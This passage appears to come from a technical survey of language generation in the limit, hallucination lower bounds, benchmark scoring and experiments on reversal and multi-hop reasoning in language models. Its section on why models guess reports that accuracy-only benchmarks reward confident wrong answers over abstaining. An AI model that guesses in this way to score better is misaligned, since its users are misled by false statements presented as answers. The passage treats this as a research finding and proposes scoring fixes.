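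The missing-number game shows how little the generator may know about K. Suppose the missing number is odd and the adversary reveals only even numbers. Any odd number could still be the missing one, so the generator can never name a candidate language that is sure to lie inside K. It can still generate by avoiding more and more of the possible missing numbers at once. The general algorithm does this by working with the strings that several candidates have in common.

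If the adversary reveals only a tiny part of the language, α/2 is close to zero, so a generator that must eventually stop making errors can guarantee almost no coverage. Strauss and colleagues found that coverage can approach 1 if the generator may keep making errors forever at a vanishing rate. For example, a generator that errs only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes about 20 errors in its first million outputs, and its share of errors tends to zero.

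The tradeoff between errors and breadth differs from list to list. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every combination of error rate and density, there is a list that allows exactly that combination and nothing stricter. It is not yet known when a higher error rate allows more breadth.

#### Holes that an average conceals

A generator can have a high density and still miss whole regions. For example, it might produce every positive integer except those from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k, for each k. Its output would have a density of 1, but the gaps would grow without limit. The gap for k = 20 starts at 1,048,576 and is 21 numbers long. In a language model, a gap like this might be a topic or style that the model leaves out even though its output looks varied overall.

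Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measure breadth by the worst-covered long stretch, wherever it lies. Under this measure, the earlier positive result fails for some lists, where any generator that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty.

Whether this happens depends on how the candidates nest. A candidate has rank 0 if some finite set of its strings rules out every smaller candidate inside it. Candidates that meet this condition once the rank 0 candidates are removed have rank 1, and so on. In the missing-number game, each "all except n" has rank 0 because no other candidate lies inside it, and the full set of integers has rank 1. Angluin's condition for identification requires every candidate to have rank 0. Any finite rank is enough for a generator to cover close to half of every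 sufficiently long stretch. A generator can therefore cover the missing-number language evenly, although no learner can identify it.

Kleinberg and Wei (2026) show in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* that when the rank is infinite, the best guarantee can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If the strings lie along a line, one generator can achieve the best possible guarantee for every candidate at once. This can become impossible with two or more coordinates, and language models usually represent a text by many. A generator that covers one candidate as well as it can may have to cover another less well, so its designer has to decide which candidates matter more.

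### The cost in examples and memory

"Eventually" can mean after a very large number of examples. In the missing-number game, no fixed number is enough, because any next output may be the missing number. For a finite list of candidate languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some fixed number is enough. Let d be the largest number of strings shared by any group of candidates that has only finitely many strings in common. After d + 1 different examples, the remaining candidates must share infinitely many strings, and the generator can safely output those. For instance, if two languages share exactly five strings, the adversary can reveal those five without ruling out either language, but a sixth example rules one out.

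The trouble is that d can be enormous. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, calculated it for standard kinds of formal language. For regular languages over an alphabet of a letters, each recognised by a machine with at most s states, a list of k languages needs at most

a^(s^k)

examples. With two letters, ten states and three languages, that is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. Some lists really do need numbers on this scale.

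For context-free languages, which are defined by grammars that allow nesting, no algorithm can calculate how many examples are enough, even for two languages. Arenas and colleagues prove this by turning any computer program into a pair of grammars. If the program halts after t steps, the two languages share exactly 2ᵗ strings. An algorithm that could calculate how many examples are enough could therefore also calculate a number of steps after which a program that is still running will never halt. It could then be used to decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

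These are worst cases, in which the adversary waits as long as it can before presenting a string that the candidates don't share. Ordinary examples might separate the candidates much sooner. But the results show that the general theorem does not establish whether generation is feasible.

Generating valid strings doesn't always require remembering past examples. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, studied a generator that remembers only the current example and outputs an infinite set of strings at each step instead of one. If the adversary repeats each string only finitely often, then for every countable list, some such generator eventually outputs only valid sets. In the missing-number game, it can respond to each number x with "all numbers larger than x". Eventually every example is larger than the missing number, so every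 set is valid from then on. If the adversary could repeat 1 forever, this generator would keep outputting sets that contain the missing number.

Forgetting does reduce breadth. For a list of five languages, the best density that a generator without memory can guarantee is 1/6, and it can guarantee this only at infinitely many steps, not at every step. Remembering the last hundred examples doesn't help in the worst case, because the adversary can put long runs of uninformative strings between the informative ones. If the generator can choose which examples to keep, the guarantee for five languages rises to 1/3 with one example, 1/2 with two and 1 with three.

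Restricting the learner harms identification far more than generation. A learner that remembers only its last guess can fail to identify the right language from a list of three. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a privacy requirement that changing any one example should barely affect the probabilities of the outputs. Generation is still possible for every countable list under this requirement, but identification is impossible if the list contains one language inside another.

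### From the game to language models

The theorem implies that a long run of valid new outputs doesn't establish that a real model has worked out the underlying rule, since an ideal generator can produce such a run forever without doing so. But the theorem doesn't show that trained networks generate without learning the rule. Othello-GPT could have predicted legal moves without encoding the board, but the editing experiments showed that it did encode it.

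Kleinberg and Mullainathan's positive result also doesn't show that hallucinations will disappear with more data. A language model trains on a fixed amount of text, and the theorem guarantees only that errors end at some finite step, which may come after the training text runs out. The theorem is therefore consistent with the finding that an opponent could push the chess networks into illegal moves even after they had trained on 10 million games. A network also doesn't run anything like the algorithm in the table. It has no list of candidates that is certain to include the right one, and training doesn't discard every hypothesis that conflicts with an example.

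The negative results apply to any architecture, but only if it has no more information than the learner in the game. Real developers have more, because people rate answers, software tests code, and ordinary text labels some claims as false, as in "It is a myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon". A practical detector can also be useful without being right about everything. The equivalence with identification therefore doesn't show that such detectors must fail, though it does suggest that just adding more correct text is a poor way to build one.

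Unlike the game's examples, some real text is false. The basic algorithm discards any candidate that lacks a revealed string, so one false example can make it discard K itself. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) studies versions of the game with such errors. Model-written text can also end up in later training data. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a formal library of results in this field, includes a proof about an adversary that can feed the generator's own outputs back to it. With only three candidate languages, this adversary can defeat any deterministic generator that has to name a candidate lying inside K, even if the generator has unlimited memory.

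The strings in the game also have no meaning. Karbasi and colleagues interpret each candidate language as a possible world and its strings as the statements that are true there. A valid output is then a true statement, but it need not be informative. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts, if each prompt has arbitrarily long valid continuations in every candidate language. Given the prompt "Ana was born on", a generator could satisfy the theorem with "a day of the week". Someone who wants to know Ana's birthday needs one particular continuation, and the examples may not determine it.

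Finally, the generator in the game outputs a single string or set, whereas a language model spreads probability over many continuations. If any of that probability stays on invalid continuations, sampling will keep producing errors. A model could avoid this by putting all its probability on strings that are certain to be valid. But its probabilities would then no longer match how often things are true, and a separate theorem shows that a model with such a match must sometimes generate false statements about arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

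## Birthdays and other arbitrary facts: when a calibrated model must invent

A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them. Knowing Ana's job, home town and children gives no reason to prefer 7 March to any other date. A legal Othello move follows from the earlier moves, and Carla's grandmother follows from two parent links, but a model can learn a birthday only from text that states it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary. They contrast them with systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, which a learner can work out from a rule even if nobody has written them down.

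An invented birthday is also hard to detect. All 365 dates fit everything else the model has learned, so a consistency check wouldn't rule out any of them.

### A calibrated model and a stranger

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to text generators. They group together all the statements that a model generates with the same probability. The model is calibrated if the total probability it gives each group equals that group's share of the text that the training data came from. They also assume ideal training data, in which every statement is true.

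Suppose the source states many people's birthdays, but the training sample leaves out Zoe's. A calibrated model can give each date a probability of 1/365. No forecast could be better, but a date sampled from it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. If the sample mentions her birthday once, an ideal learner can memorise it, although a real network may not retain it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

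### The facts that appear once

How often a calibrated model has to invent depends on how much the training data leave out. The missing mass measures this as the probability that the next statement from the same source is absent from the training sample. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of statements that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the size of the sample.

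This works because a statement removed at random from the sample is absent from the rest exactly when it appeared only once. The share of statements that appeared only once therefore estimates how often a fresh statement will be new.

Suppose that, of ten birthday statements, five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, one gives Ana's and one gives Ben's. Two of the four people appear only once, and the formula divides that count by the number of statements, not the number of people, so the estimate is 2/10, or 20%.

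Kalai and Vempala's bound says that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

h ≥ M − C − 3R/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ) / n),

where

- h is the hallucination rate, the probability that a generated statement is false;
- M is the Good-Turing estimate;
- C is the miscalibration, which is 0 for a calibrated model and at most 1;
- R is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to plausible false ones;
- n is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact;
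- γ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.

The bound also requires that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and equally common on average. If the missing mass is 20%, a calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

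### When 20% of birthday statements are singletons

Suppose a corpus has 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them give a person's birthday that is stated nowhere else in the corpus. M is then 0.20, and the last term of the bound is tiny. But each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so R is about 1/364, and at 99% confidence 3R/γ is 0.82. The lower bound on the hallucination rate is therefore negative, so it doesn't rule out a rate of zero. Birthdays also violate the assumption about unseen statements, because learning that Ana was born on 7 March rules out her other 364 dates. The original bound suits facts such as citations better, since the plausible false ones vastly outnumber the real ones.

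Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that handles birthdays. It treats each person as a separate question and allows "I don't know" as an answer. With N training examples, it guarantees with 99% probability that

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of examples whose question gets an answer exactly once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ is again a measure of miscalibration. For this corpus with δ = 0, the result is

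0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.180.

They also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most about 20.1% here, so the bound is nearly tight. The bound is much weaker for smaller corpora. With one million statements and the same 20%, it guarantees a minimum error rate of only about 7.7%.

The learner that nearly matches the bound memorises all the birthdays it saw once (the singletons) and errs only on people whose birthdays it never saw. The singletons matter because they indicate how often such people will come up, so these percentages don't imply that the model gets the singletons themselves wrong.

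### Turning a generator into a checker

The proof of the newer bound connects generating answers with checking them. Kalai and colleagues set up a test called Is-It-Valid, in which a checker must tell valid strings from plausible errors. Half of the items are valid strings, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training source, and half are errors, all equally likely.

Any generator can serve as the checker. Let V be the set of valid strings, E now the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| their sizes. The checker accepts a string if the generator gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Then

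err ≥ 2 · err_check − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the generator produces an error, and err_check is the share of test items that the checker misclassifies. A is the set of strings the checker accepts, and δ is the difference between the generator's total probability for A and A's share of the training source. δ measures only a weak form of calibration because it compares the totals at a single threshold.

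Poor checking forces errors in generation because each kind of mistake has a counterpart:

- Accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the checker accepts it, the generator produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much.
- Rejecting a valid string. Rejected valid strings make up twice as much of the training source as of the test, and calibration requires the generator to give rejected strings that much probability in total. The valid ones can hold at most |V|/|E| of it, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors.

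For Zoe, |E| is 364. If a generator gives every date a probability of 1/365, each is below the threshold, so the checker rejects them all, including the right one. The checker therefore misjudges half of the test, and by the inequality, the generator's error rate must be close to 1.

The implication runs in one direction only, because a generator whose probabilities separate truths from random falsehoods can still usually say something false. Suppose a generator gives Zoe's true birthday a probability of 0.01 and one false date 0.99. Both probabilities are above the threshold, so the checker accepts both dates and rejects the other 363. The checker misjudges only 0.14% of the test and δ is 0, but the generator is wrong 99% of the time.

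### What abstaining changes

The inequality limits a generator only when δ is small. The table applies it to three ways of answering a question about Zoe's birthday, which is 2 October. In this example, the training source always answers with the date, and "I don't know" counts as a valid answer.

| What the model does | δ | Error rate the inequality forces | Actual error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
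| Samples from 365 equally likely dates | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always says "7 March" | 1 | None | 100% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 1 | None | 0% |

The theorem does not limit a model that always abstains, because such a model is miscalibrated. It outputs "I don't know" far more often than that answer appears in its training text. A model that abstains exactly as often as people do in the training text is still calibrated, so the bound still applies. The theorem therefore limits a sampler that has to answer as often as people do in text, and people rarely write about birthdays they don't know.

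Always saying "7 March" is also miscalibrated and doesn't help. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a general version of this. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about facts, any model with a nonzero innovation rate almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. A model that spreads this probability widely puts nearly all of it on falsehoods, and one that concentrates it on a few statements has no way to choose the true ones.

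In this setting, a model can avoid hallucination only by never producing an unseen statement. This doesn't necessarily rule out generating new facts in other settings, because the result assumes that the training data give no clue about which unseen statements are true. The setting also defines truth only by what the source might contain. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on outputs could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

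Standard pre-training pushes models towards calibration. If δ isn't zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the accepted strings by a common factor would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to make such improvements. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this argument. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities were well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. Developers can thus train a model to abstain, but this means training it to do more than imitate text.

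### Facts that follow a pattern

The birthday bound assumes that no rule determines the answer. When there is a rule, a learner that finds it can judge statements it has never seen, so the missing mass does not imply a minimum error rate. The earlier inequality still applies, but err_check can be close to zero. This is why the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games could nearly always choose a legal move in games it had not seen.

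Models also make errors on systematic facts, but for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. The correct completions of "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model makes the same prediction for both and must be wrong at least half the time if they are equally common. A model that looks further back doesn't have this problem. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and found the one D.

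False citations are a less obvious case. A published article is usually cited in several places, such as indexes and its author's web page, so few citations should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there's no statistical need for models to invent citations, and suggest limited capacity as one cause. They also point out that the distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts isn't always clear. Someone who reads that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday can infer that she has eaten at Salumeria, even if that isn't written anywhere.

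### Why models still guess

A model could learn to abstain after pre-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. Guessing Zoe's birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for abstaining, but may still score it below an answer that contains a hallucination.

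They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining. A model that is right with probability p then expects to earn

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A well-behaved model would answer when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and abstain otherwise, and researchers could check this by varying t. Kalai and colleagues want this scoring in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if every other leaderboard rewarded guessing. Their peer-reviewed successor paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), again blames both next-word training and accuracy-based evaluation.

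The arithmetic in the scoring argument is correct, but we would need evidence to know how much of current models' guessing it explains, since developers can also train on human ratings, internal tests and penalties that no public leaderboard uses.

### Objections and replies

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, objected that companies have little reason to adopt the remedy. According to Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, he argued that it could greatly increase costs and that users might leave if ChatGPT admitted ignorance on even 30% of questions. This objection concerns business rather than the mathematics. The 30% figure is hypothetical, and users who could lose money or harm their health because of a wrong answer may well prefer an admission of ignorance.

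Others have read the theorems as proof that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the 2025 paper, rejects this because models can abstain. It accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions are impossible to answer. Search helps with birthdays that appear on a web page, but when the search fails, ordinary grading still rewards a guess.

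The bound also may not predict anything about real models. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns considered treating it as an equation, but found that the coefficients varied greatly with the type of model, its capacity and the data. This is consistent with a lower bound, but it means that a model's hallucination rate can't be inferred directly from the share of singletons in its training data.

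Das and Srivastava's experiment offers limited support. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the previous few, and found that the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. But their judges decided whether a generated text could be a review, not whether it was true. Such models often write gibberish, so the experiment may have measured fluency more than factual error.

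### Error and abstention in 2026

The benchmark AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis, 2025) penalises wrong guesses by subtracting one point for each, while a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A model that answers 99 questions correctly and one wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

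In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, but it ranked third on the net score, with 20. By October the leading models scored much higher on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though this version had dropped questions that had become too easy. The published figures can be used to estimate how three of the models divided their responses.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
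| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (original version, spring) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (version 1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (version 1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on version 1.1, but Carbon has the highest net score, 54 to Fable's 46. Fable would win on a test that counted only correct answers, and Carbon would win if the test deducted more than about half a point for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues describe this effect of grading, although we can't tell from these figures whether grading caused either model's behaviour.

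Carbon's abstentions and partial answers exceed the 30% in Xing's warning, but these are expert-level questions, harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. A model can also have a low hallucination rate and still know little. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but it ranked outside the top three on net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis list, at 1%.

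None of this tests the theorem directly, because the questions mix arbitrary facts with ones a model could work out, and developers have trained all these models well beyond the calibrated stage. But Carbon's 5% shows that a model can decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. To do that, it only needs to represent some sign that the fact is missing, not the fact itself.

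## Unstated consequences: deriving new facts from learned ones

Reasoning can produce the name of Carla's grandmother from two facts about her family, but it can't produce Zoe's birthday. Experiments since 2023 show that language models make such deductions very unevenly. Their success can depend on something as trivial as the order of words in a training sentence.

### The reversal curse

The simplest consequence of a fact is the same fact stated in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this with fictional people whose names and descriptions were generated by GPT-4, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". One set of 900 training sentences, with 30 paraphrases of each fact, always gave the name before the description, and another always gave the description first. They added a third set with both orders so that the models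 could learn that such facts are reversible.

After fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 model on these sentences, they asked about the people in new words.

| Order in the training sentences | Correct when the question has the same order | Correct when the order is reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% score is lower partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reversed test, the model was given a description and was no more likely to produce the right name than a random name from the training set, so drawing more samples wouldn't help. The result was the same with larger datasets and other models.

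The models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, as GPT-4 did easily. The difficulty arises with facts learned in training, because a sentence that begins "Daphne Barrington is" trains the model to predict the description from the name, not the name from the description.

Some other training methods do require the model to predict the name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and this also helped.

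In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined why such remedies work. Across four benchmarks, reversal succeeded only when training made the model predict the missing name. Their probes suggest that the network then stores the two directions as separate entries. If so, a model can answer both questions correctly without storing the fact as one record, and correcting one direction could leave the other unchanged.

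Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked to name the child of each parent, it was right only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private people. But Llama-1 models without any such training had the same gap.

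Not every sentence has a valid reverse, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. "Ana is a doctor" doesn't imply that any doctor someone mentions is Ana. A model that reversed everything it read would draw invalid conclusions, so testing whether a model can reverse a statement is fair only when the reverse follows from the original. To address this, Berglund and colleagues used descriptions that were each meant to fit only one person.

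### Two facts from separate documents

Combining facts should be harder than reversing one. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes models trained on 693 invented chains of two facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Hay is the bridge between the two facts. For 450 chains, the training data also included the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the separate facts.

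The four models, including GPT-4o, recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, but they did no better than chance on the 243 test chains when they had to name the city immediately. In the two models whose probabilities were available, the correct city was about as unlikely as a city from a different question.

When the models could write out their steps, they usually got the answer right. Once a model has written that Russ is married to Hay, the name is part of its input, and finding Hay's birthplace is a lookup it has already learned. Without the written step, the network has to identify Hay as the spouse in its early layers and then look up the birthplace in the remaining ones. The model samples the written steps too, so if it writes the wrong spouse, it gives the wrong city.

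Balesni and colleagues considered whether the models had stored the facts in the wrong layers. If the birthplace is stored in layer 10 and the network doesn't identify Hay until layer 20, the birthplace comes too early to be used. But if the facts were scattered at random across layers, about half of the chains should still have worked. The researchers also trained the marriages into Llama's early layers and the birthplaces into later ones, but direct answers stayed close to chance.

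Direct answers did improve when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned to go straight from "Russ" to "Showing" without using Hay. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that even with the facts in the prompt, models tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains distracting premises.

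The clearest success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the invented fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 such datasets, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the combined questions directly. No training text could have contained those answers, so the model must have combined the facts, though it did so for less than a third of the questions for which it could recall both.

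### A circuit that forms after long training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, examined what a network needs to combine facts internally. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 basic facts about an invented world, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. For 95% of these, training also included some of the facts derived by combining them, about seven for every basic fact. The other 5% appeared only on their own.

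By about 14,000 steps, the network had fitted its training data but got at most 9.2% of the unseen combinations from the larger group right, which suggests that it had memorised the combinations it was trained on. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on the unseen combinations rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this kind of late generalisation "grokking". For the 5% of facts that had appeared only on their own, accuracy on combinations was still zero after two million steps.

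To find the mechanism, the researchers replaced individual activations with ones from a run on a different question and recorded how often the answer changed. They found a two-stage circuit in which the layers up to layer 5 identify the bridge and the layers above use it to retrieve the final answer. The link between the bridge and the answer was very weak when the network had just fitted its data and grew stronger as the network began to generalise. The grokked network therefore passes the tests of encoding and use for the facts that took part in combinations.

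Wang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing how much each solution must store. Memorising means storing the 40,000 basic facts and about 274,000 combined ones. The two-stage circuit needs at most two copies of the basic facts, or 80,000 entries. A standard training penalty on large parameters favours the solution that stores less, though slowly. When the researchers raised the ratio to 18 combined facts for every basic one, the network reached 96.7% on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting its training data.

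The same account explains the zero. Copying a fact into the network's upper layers reduces the training loss only if some combination uses the fact there. A fact that appears only on its own stays in the lower layers, where the second stage can't access it.

This may also be why Balesni and colleagues' models failed with invented birthplaces and sometimes succeeded with Scala. None of the birthplaces in the test chains had served as the second part of a combination, while facts about Scala probably do so often in ordinary text. But placing the birthplaces in later layers didn't help, so where the model stores a fact can't be the whole explanation.

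### Facts that a model can repeat but not use

Balesni and colleagues suspected that the problem was how the network represents the bridge entity. A network that learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" learns to output the name "Hay", but the activations that produce a name may differ from those that a later lookup needs as input.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this by changing facts that models already had, such as the country a person belongs to. After ordinary fine-tuning, three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters stated the new fact 97% to 100% of the time, but correctly answered only about 30% of questions that depended on it, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. With their original facts, they correctly answered 51% to 54% of such questions. In many of their errors, they gave the intermediate answer, such as the country instead of its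 head of state.

Shi then intervened on the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "the country she is a citizen of". If the new country is Japan, the intervention replaces the phrase's activations in a middle layer with those the original model produces when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5, one of the models, this raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on the editing method. Inserting activations for the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20%. The later lookup therefore worked, but fine-tuning had given it the wrong input.

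Shi's remedy adds a term to the training objective:

L = ‖h(d) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖²,

where h(d) is the activation at the end of a description d, such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e(o) is the original model's activation when it reads the new country's name. Minimising L makes the description look, to the later layers, like the name of the country. A second term keeps the countries of other people where they were.

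With this method, Qwen2.5 answered 71% of the dependent questions correctly, compared with 54% using its own knowledge. On Balesni and colleagues' mixture of invented and real facts, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%, and would have been 67% if the questions had named the real entity.

The 71% score includes any answer that contains the right name. When Shi also rejected answers that named the bridge or the outdated answer, the score fell to 50%, still above the 35% for the model's own knowledge. After the edits, Qwen2.5 kept only 66% of its correct answers about the same relation for other people, though this was better than the 42% it kept after ordinary fine-tuning. These results are weak evidence about today's leading models, because the largest model Shi tested has 14 billion parameters and none of the tests allowed written reasoning.

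### Inferring what no document states

In the experiments so far, each premise appeared in a training sentence. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model can also infer something that is only implicit in thousands of examples. They gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) meaningless labels such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and compass directions from the labeled cities to known cities.

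One training example gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, which places the city on a circle around Sydney. A second distance narrows the location to about two points, and a third usually determines it. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that nearby places wouldn't reveal the answer. They also added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't match figures the model had memorised. Each label appeared in 5,045 examples, and no example named the hidden city.

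Ten trained copies of the model had an average error of 283 km on new distances to faraway cities. When asked what city the label stood for, they named it 56% of the time. A model that knew only which five cities were in the set would be right 20% of the time by guessing. Given a choice between foods from the hidden city's country and foods from its neighbours, the trained copies put 57% of their probability on the right one.

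The models did this without writing any intermediate steps. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, again allowing no written reasoning, the model essentially failed. They conclude that the fine-tuned models probably identified the cities during fine-tuning, not while processing the question.

A model can locate Paris from distances but can't infer "B is A" from "A is B", probably because training rewards only the first. Representing City 50337 as Paris improves thousands of predictions at once, because the model has already learned how far Paris is from other places. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director" doesn't reward the model for producing her name when given the film. The food question also resembles the Scala case, since both use a new label for an entity the model learned about in pre-training.

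In a second task, models learned simple functions, such as x + 14, from separate input-output pairs. They could often write the function in code and find the input for a given output, which looks like an exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models could use what they already knew about inverting functions. The models were much worse at combining two learned functions, scoring only 6 percentage points above the baseline.

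These 2024 results come from models that were replaced long ago, and the researchers call the ability unreliable. But it extends beyond places and numbers. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which a model trained on text saying that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. Models fine-tuned to make risky choices could sometimes describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) adds that models absorb more from sources whose statements agree with the rest of the training data.

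### Deductive closure training

If a model can draw a conclusion when the premise is in its prompt, developers can have it do so in advance and train it on the result. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Start with a seed statement, which can come from a trusted source or from the model.
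2. Prompt the model to write statements that the seed implies and statements that contradict it.
3. Ask the model how probable each statement is, including the seed.
4. Among the ways of labelling the statements true or false that respect these logical relations, choose the most probable.
5. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

Suppose the seed is "Meiji was the last emperor of Japan", and the model wrongly gives it a probability of 0.6. It gives 0.3 to the implication "Japan had no emperor after Meiji died" and 0.9 to the contradiction "Meiji's son succeeded him as emperor". If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, so this labelling scores

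0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018.

If the seed is false, the other two labels are free, and the best labelling scores

0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252.

The procedure therefore rejects the seed, although the model alone assigned it a probability above 50%. This is a form of the correction test applied during training, before anyone asks a question. When developers want to add a fact, they use it as the seed, fix it as true, and discard whatever conflicts with it.

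Akyürek and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B. With no outside information, the method raised the model's accuracy at judging claims about people and things from 71.7% to 83.5%, compared with 77.5% without the consistency step. The share of contradictory pairs in which the model called both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. Training only on the model's own most probable seed statements gave 80.0% accuracy, which isn't clearly worse than the full method given such small samples.

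It also reduced the reversal curse. After training on sentences that name a celebrity's parent, the model could name the child 48.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy at naming the parent fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. With fictitious people and descriptions, accuracy rose less, to between 10% and 16%.

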